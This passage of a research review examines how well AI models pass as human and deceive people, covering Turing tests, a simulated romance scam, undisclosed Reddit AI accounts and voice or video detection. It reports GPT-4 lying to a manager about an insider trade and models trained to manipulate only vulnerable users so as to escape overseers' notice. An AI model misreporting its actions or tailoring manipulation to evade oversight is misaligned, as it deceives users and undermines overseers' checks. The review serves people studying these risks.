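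The comparison with acting doesn't settle the question either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) explains that on the traditional definition, actors don't lie when they speak false lines, because they don't intend the audience to believe them. But an actor who used a line about dying young to convince the audience that he was ill would be lying. The Turing-test persona resembles this second actor, since the interrogator is meant to believe it. Shkolnikov instead makes a comparison with a person who reads out a misleading script that someone else wrote. The listener is still deceived, but the scriptwriter devised the strategy.

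The interrogator has also agreed to a game in which she knows one witness will try to mislead her. Some definitions of lying exclude such cases. The encyclopedia quotes one that requires the attempt to mislead to come "without forewarning", and describes another, by the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, under which the speaker must think the listener is justified in trusting what he says. Under either definition, a witness who types "yeah im human" arguably isn't lying.

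An interrogator who agrees to a Turing test can still be deceived, although her consent makes the deception harmless. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* gives feints in sport as an example of deception without lying. A footballer who falls for a feint agreed to play a game that allows feints, but still has a false belief about where the ball is going. However, the test leaves out the betrayal of someone who relies on the speaker to be honest, such as a patient who asks a hospital's chat service whether she is talking to a nurse.

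Jones and Bergen's 2024 review offers a definition between these extremes. In *strategic deception*, a system that can give true answers selectively misleads people when its instructions or rewards favour doing so. This definition suits the Turing test well because researchers can check it from behaviour alone. In the disclosure studies, the same models admit to being AI under neutral instructions and hide it when told to. This counts as strategic deception even if someone else chose the strategy.

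### Nothing depends on the verdict

An interrogator who picks the wrong witness loses nothing. Jones and Bergen paid their Prolific workers the same whether or not they were right. The model also doesn't have to persuade the interrogator to change her mind about a vaccine, click a link or send money. A man might believe he is talking to a real woman and still refuse to pay for her flight home.

Researchers measure this further step separately, by asking people what they think before and after a conversation or by observing what they do. The studies in Jones and Bergen's 2024 review show that a model can succeed at this without passing as human. In one, by Costello and colleagues, people knowingly talked to an AI, GPT-4 Turbo, about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 16.5 percentage points compared with a control group, and the effect was still there two months later.

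In another study, by Salvi and colleagues, people debated either a person or GPT-4 without being told which. They recognised AI opponents about 75% of the time, so GPT-4 would have done badly in a Turing test. Yet when GPT-4 had basic information about its opponents, such as their age and politics, their odds of moving towards its position were 82% higher than in debates between two people.

Other studies in the review gave participants a stake in the outcome. Benton and colleagues gave people 30 minutes to make a simulated business decision based on 40,000 words of documents. Participants could use a language model for help and earned a $30 bonus if they chose correctly. When the researchers told the model to sabotage the decision aggressively, 56% of participants chose wrongly, compared with 19% of those with a helpful model. Many followed the bad advice even though they knew it came from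 an AI model.

Passing as human could sometimes make persuasion easier. Karinshak and colleagues found that people rated messages about vaccines as more trustworthy and persuasive when the label attributed them to doctors or a public health agency instead of an AI, regardless of who had written them. A model that passes as a doctor might gain the same advantage. But the Turing test can't measure that advantage, because it ends as soon as the interrogator decides who is human.

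The review's journal version, *Lies, damned lies, and language statistics* (2026), concludes that models are already roughly as persuasive as untrained people. GPT-4.5 did much better at seeming human, usually beating real people. These findings concern different abilities, and anyone estimating how many people would fall for a scam needs both.

### Passing as a particular person

The test leaves out impersonation of a particular person. A witness that only has to seem human can invent details about its life. If it claims to have had cold pasta for lunch, the interrogator can't check, and almost any ordinary answer is believable. Someone impersonating a man's brother to him has to get the facts right, because the man knows many of them.

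Wellyanto and colleagues tested this harder task in their Personal Imitation Game, in which a model posed as the lead author in front of his friends. They point out that imitating someone better than his friends do, beating the person himself and being indistinguishable from him are three different things, but they played too few rounds to establish any of them.

The researchers hid from participants that an AI was playing. When asked afterwards, only 6 of the 20 participants said they had suspected it. Since 13 had picked the real author over the model, at least 7 of them must have done so without suspecting an AI. To those participants, the model seemed human but less like their friend than the real author did.

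Several participants thought the model overdid the author's style by using too many emojis, repeating "Yo bruh" three times and writing "let's gooooo" too early in the conversation. One called it incompetent and noticed that it didn't argue back, whereas the real author would have. These mistakes would matter much less in an ordinary Turing test, where the interrogator doesn't know how a stranger usually reacts to an insult.

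The model also used its information poorly. It mentioned an Egyptian temple in a New York museum, and a friend who looked it up wasn't sure that the author had ever been to New York. The real author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the interrogator had been to a bachelor party, and the interrogator recognised him from that. The model received the same exchange but didn't respond to it.

The comparison with the model was somewhat unfair to the author, who had to answer two interrogators at once while a separate copy of the model played each game. He might have won more often if he could have given each friend his full attention.

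The result also depends heavily on who is judging. Wellyanto and colleagues describe another project, the Individual Turing Test, in which acquaintances ranked replies by how likely a particular person was to have written them. Current methods for imitating a person failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers. A model posing as a chief executive might therefore fool a new employee long before it could fool someone who knows the executive well.

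### Hiding an aim from overseers

Some researchers worry that a misaligned AI system, one with aims its developers don't want, could hide those aims from the people who oversee it. Those people already know that it is an AI, so seeming human wouldn't help. The system would have to convince them of something else, such as that it had followed the rules while it worked unobserved. They might be able to check this by looking at records of its actions, running the same task again or comparing its report with what it did, whereas an interrogator in a Turing test has only a few short messages from a stranger.

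An experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, also in Jones and Bergen's 2024 review, comes closer to this situation. GPT-4 managed a simulated stock portfolio and received an insider tip. Its instructions warned that management would be unhappy to discover it had acted on such information. It used the tip more often than not, and when asked about the trade, it gave a different explanation more than 80% of the time, though nobody had told it to lie. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) quotes written reasoning from the experiment in which the model plans a reply that won't raise suspicion. A manager might have believed the reply unless they could read that reasoning.

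Shkolnikov objects that the experiment doesn't show GPT-4 had a deceptive aim of its own. The researchers supplied the role, the pressure to make money and the tip, and changing the instructions greatly changed how often it made the trade. This is a good reason not to treat the result as proof of such an aim, but the false report would harm a manager who relied on it just as much either way. In separate experiments on two families of openly available models, Shkolnikov also found evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a misleading answer.

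A model can mislead a manager about what it has done without being good at seeming human. In the Canterbury experiment, interrogators almost always recognised GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. A low score in a Turing test therefore doesn't show that a model can't hide what it has done.

A system might also have to treat people differently to avoid detection. Williams and colleagues, whose work the review describes, trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulation. In a therapy task, the models learned to manipulate vulnerable users 95% of the time and others only 2% of the time. An overseer who tested the models only with the less vulnerable users would have seen almost no manipulation. A system in a Turing test doesn't need to be selective, since it can present the same teenage persona to everyone.

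Passing a Turing test adds only a little to the worry that a model has hidden aims. It shows that the model can keep up a false story under questioning, so overseers can't count on a deceptive model to give itself away in a short conversation. It doesn't show that the model has aims to hide, would choose to hide them, or could hide them from people with access to its records. Passing as human would help a misaligned system more directly in dealing with outsiders, such as a contractor who would give a password to a colleague but not to an AI.

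## Do the results hold for people who are not looking for a machine?

Interrogators in a Turing test are watching for a machine because the experimenters have told them to expect one. A contractor who gets a message from a supposed colleague has no particular reason to wonder whether the colleague is a person. Jones and Bergen therefore argued in 2024 that their results "likely set a lower bound" on how well models could deceive people who aren't on the alert.

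This argument is strong for short chats. Suspicious people ask harder questions, so transcripts of Turing tests may contain more clues than ordinary conversations, as Hager and colleagues point out. Suspicious people also doubt real humans. Interrogators in 2024 judged only 67% of human witnesses to be human, while people chatting normally would presumably accept almost everyone.

If people who are not looking for a machine accepted 95% of real partners as human, but were otherwise as good as the 2024 interrogators at telling people from machines, GPT-4's pass rate would rise from 54% to about 90% under the signal detection formula. ELIZA's would also rise, from 22% to about 67%, so people's trust, rather than the model's skill, would account for much of GPT-4's gain.

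But a five-minute game is also easier for the model in several ways. The interrogator is a stranger with no shared past to ask about, has nothing to lose and can't check anything. Tom, the victim of the romance scam, could ask Claire for a video call, look up her army unit or show her messages to a friend. The model playing Claire would also have to remember what it had told him for weeks, with new chances to make a mistake each day.

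### A week on WhatsApp

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the trust-building stage of a romance scam. For seven days, 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The researchers told the volunteers that both partners were people. In fact, one was a member of the university's staff with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, instructed to deny being an AI. The chats were platonic and text only.

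The model needed much more than a persona prompt. Every morning the software gave it a new prompt with the character's life story, a plan for the day, summaries of the previous days and the last 20 messages. The software also split long replies into bursts, added typos, delayed answers by minutes, restarted the conversation after long silences and kept the character offline at night.

The model still made mistakes. It forgot a participant's name and introduced itself a second time, but participants accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today." Some had doubts, usually because their partner seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that the partner was human. One asked her partner whether he was using AI to answer her, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects.

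When the researchers then revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. The chats must therefore have contained evidence that participants could use once they had a reason to. Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight bias, which can make people feel that the signs were obvious all along but doesn't explain how they picked the right partner.

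Their true accuracy was probably between 71% and 99%. In the 15-minute games against GPT-5, interrogators who knew about the test from the start were right 41% of the time. The models, characters and human partners all differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that people can recognize a machine over a long relationship when they wouldn't in a short game, but that they may not notice unless something prompts them to consider whether they're talking to one.

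A scammer needs the victim to act before that happens. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 participants, 46% installed the model's app and 18% installed the human's, which corresponds to 10 and 4 people. That difference would be significant on a standard test for paired answers only if all four who installed the human's app also installed the model's. The partners also recommended different kinds of app, with the human suggesting a puzzle game and the model a productivity tool.

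The evidence on trust is stronger. Participants rated the model as more trustworthy overall than their human partners (p = 0.007) and sent it 70–80% of their messages. But the human partners did this as part of their normal jobs, and the researchers expect real scammers to do better.

The study may have made deception easier in other ways. The researchers had vouched for both partners, and participants had to keep talking to them, whereas a dating-app user can just stop replying. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew. The researchers attributed this to lack of time or interest, but some could have lost interest because a partner seemed artificial. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending money.

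Real scammers have advantages that witnesses in a Turing test lack. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations and found that operators drop targets whose doubts persist. The people who would make the best interrogators may therefore never reach the stage where they could lose money. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT daily. They routinely used it to translate, polish and draft messages, while a human operator still ran the conversation. The operator can catch a mistake that would expose a model working alone.

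### Undisclosed accounts on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI on people who didn't know they were in a study. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that users "never raised concerns" that AI had written the comments.

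That silence is weak evidence that the users were deceived. Someone who suspected a comment could have ignored it or told a moderator privately. When the moderators revealed the experiment, in a post listed in the AI Incident Database as *META* (2025), they had to explain that the forum's Rule 3 didn't stop people from discussing the fake accounts. Users may therefore have worried that calling someone a bot would break the rules. The Zurich summary also measured success by how often people said a comment had changed their view, which doesn't require them to believe that a person wrote it.

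The accounts hardly had to hold a conversation either. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and found them spread over 1,515 threads, usually one per thread. The median length was 226 words, compared with the Turing-test persona's five-word replies. For each post, the software generated 16 replies, had a language model choose the best and normally waited at least ten minutes before posting it. A researcher reviewed every comment. The software also skipped posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023, which removed another possible clue.

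Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the AI comments falsely claimed a personal identity or experience, such as a profession or a trauma. They also found that the AI comments cited outside sources more often than human comments and relied less on personal experience, so the texts contained some evidence of their origin.

On the public record, Reddit's own systems were better than its users at detecting the accounts. The researchers said that 21 of their 34 accounts were shadow-banned within two weeks, which hid their posts from everyone else (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). This doesn't show that Reddit recognised AI writing, because a platform can also flag accounts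 by how they are created and run.

The experiment is best known for the dispute over its ethics. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and the forum's rules ban undisclosed AI comments. The accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In one condition, software also inferred users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts so that arguments could be tailored to them. The moderators said they would have refused permission, and that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the university's ethics commission.

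The researchers replied that people who have consented don't behave as they would around real bad actors, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The moderators answered that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on its users. A downloaded copy is enough for studying persuasion, but researchers can't use it to test whether people notice a live AI account.

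The ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The university first argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, but Ho reports that the researchers then decided not to publish them. Gressel and colleagues found a better compromise for studying detection. Their participants agreed to join a study and have their chats recorded, and learned the truth at the end, but they knew that someone was observing them.

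### Suspicion without a warning

Some people outside experiments also suspect that they are talking to an AI. *Are you an AI?* (2026) examined 1,157 crisis-counselling chats in which the client suspected that the counsellor was using AI or was one. More than two thirds of these suspicions arose in the first half of the conversation. They were associated with questions the counsellor hadn't answered directly, repetitive or impersonal replies, and slow responses. Human counsellors can do all of these things too, for example when they are handling several chats or following a standard script.

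In 84% of the chats, the counsellor reassured the client. Other counsellors steered the conversation back to the client's problem without answering. About half of those clients moved on, while the rest kept pressing, became frustrated or left. A model instructed to deny being an AI can reassure someone as easily as a person can. Gressel and colleagues put five direct questions or challenges to each of three models, 20 times each, and no model admitted to being an AI while playing the scam character.

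People also mistake other people for bots. In March 2026, *RealityTest* collected Reddit threads about uncertain identities, including one by a dating-app user whose match had taken them for a bot and stopped replying. The study searched for such threads, so they can't show how common the mistake is. As people become warier, they may behave more like interrogators in everyday conversation, and the laboratory deception rate would then underestimate the everyday rate by less.

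Being told by a trusted source that a partner is human can remove much of that wariness. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, participants talked to an AI that the researchers had labelled as human. Their feeling of closeness to it rose by 1.16 points on the study's scale, compared with 1.10 points after talking to a real person. A stranger online comes with no such guarantee, so the result shows how people respond to an AI once they believe it is human, not how easily the AI could convince them that it is.

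Another field experiment gives a reason not to assume that effects grow outside the laboratory. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a chatbot that covertly argued against people's opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation. Participants knew they were using a chatbot, but not that it was trying to persuade them. The result still shows that an AI can have much less influence when it has to wait for the subject to come up in ordinary use.

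### Voice and video

A human voice and face seem much harder for a machine to imitate than human words. In *Human or Machine?*, 397 people judged recorded conversations, most of them 20 to 60 seconds long. They judged nine speech systems to be human 7% to 31% of the time, and real speakers 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

The researchers left out many recordings of people interrupting each other because the systems couldn't yet do this, which made the test easier for the machines than a natural conversation would be. The systems scored close to people on remembering what had been said and on logical coherence. They did worse on rhythm, emotion and hesitation, and were too quick to agree, apologise and give thanks. However, the judges knew they were looking for machines and couldn't ask questions, and the systems date from 2025 or earlier.

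Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, had 200 paid participants talk to an AI agent on a live video call without warning them that it was an AI. The agent was instructed to present itself as human. Afterwards, 80.5% of participants said they had realised within ten seconds that it was an AI, and 1% said they had never realised.

The question told participants that their partner was an AI, so some may have remembered noticing sooner than they did. None of them talked to a real person, so the study can't show how many would have claimed to recognise a human as an AI. Even so, the result is very different from that of the WhatsApp study, where participants talked to the model for a week and mostly believed it was human. The most common clues that gave the agents away were unnatural movement, the voice and facial expressions. They also took 3.8 seconds on average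 to reply, compared with about a quarter of a second between people talking face to face. Participants were more likely to rate the conversation "very realistic" than the picture or the sound.

A video call is therefore a useful but unreliable check for someone like Tom. The scam insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scammers routinely used face-swapping software for short "verification" calls. A real person talks from behind the false face, so the scammers don't need an AI that can hold a spoken conversation.

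### Beyond the United States

The persona in Jones and Bergen's three-party games had an American name and city and spoke only English. The romance-scam study instead used a software engineer from Mumbai and a social media consultant from Delhi, and its English-speaking participants came from 12 countries. The Mexican and Finnish characters in earlier studies also convinced many people, so the method doesn't depend on an American setting, although each character had to suit its audience.

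None of these studies shows whether deception is equally easy everywhere, because the models, tests and participants all differed. In the speech test, judges accepted real speakers as human less often in Chinese than in English, perhaps because they were more suspicious or because the recordings differed. Comparing a model's pass rate in one language with the human pass rate in another would therefore be misleading. It is also unclear how well the American character would work on people elsewhere, who might find it less familiar but have more trouble spotting its mistakes.

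### Which combinations are untested?

The lower-bound argument is about the effect of a warning, but none of these studies compared warned and unwarned people using the same model and conversation length. Such a comparison is difficult partly because asking people whether their partner is human also warns them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) left the question out for this reason, since most of its participants still had other conversations to come.

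An experiment could avoid this by asking each person only once, on a randomly chosen day. Some participants would need two human partners, to show how often people suspect a human of being a machine when nobody has warned them. If the researchers later falsely told this group that one partner was an AI, they could also see how confidently people find signs of a machine in what a human said.

The table compares the main settings. None of them combines an undisclosed AI with a real risk of losing money, and the longest relationship with an undisclosed AI lasted a week.

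| Study | Warned about AI? | Length | Stakes | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, text | Yes | 5 minutes | None | AI picked over a real person | GPT-4.5: 73% |
| Jones and Bergen, text | Yes | 15 minutes | None | AI picked over a real person | GPT-5: 59% |
| Wellyanto and colleagues, text | Told of an impostor, not of an AI | Up to 10 minutes | A game among friends and colleagues | AI picked over the person it imitated | 7 of 20 |
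| Gressel and colleagues, text | No, told both partners were people | 7 days | Installing a harmless app | Compliance; choice of partner after the reveal | 46% for the AI, 18% for the human; 20 of 22 then identified the AI |
| *Can AI Change Your View?*, forum posts | No | Usually one comment | Personal opinions | Users' complaints about AI | None, according to the researchers |
| *Are you an AI?*, text | No | One counselling chat | A personal crisis | Suspicions that clients voiced | Over two thirds arose in the first half |
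| *Human or Machine?*, recorded speech | Yes | Mostly 20–60 seconds | Points in a game | AI judged human | 7–31% |
| Barrington and colleagues, live video | No | One call | None | Time to realise, as recalled afterwards | 80.5% within 10 seconds |
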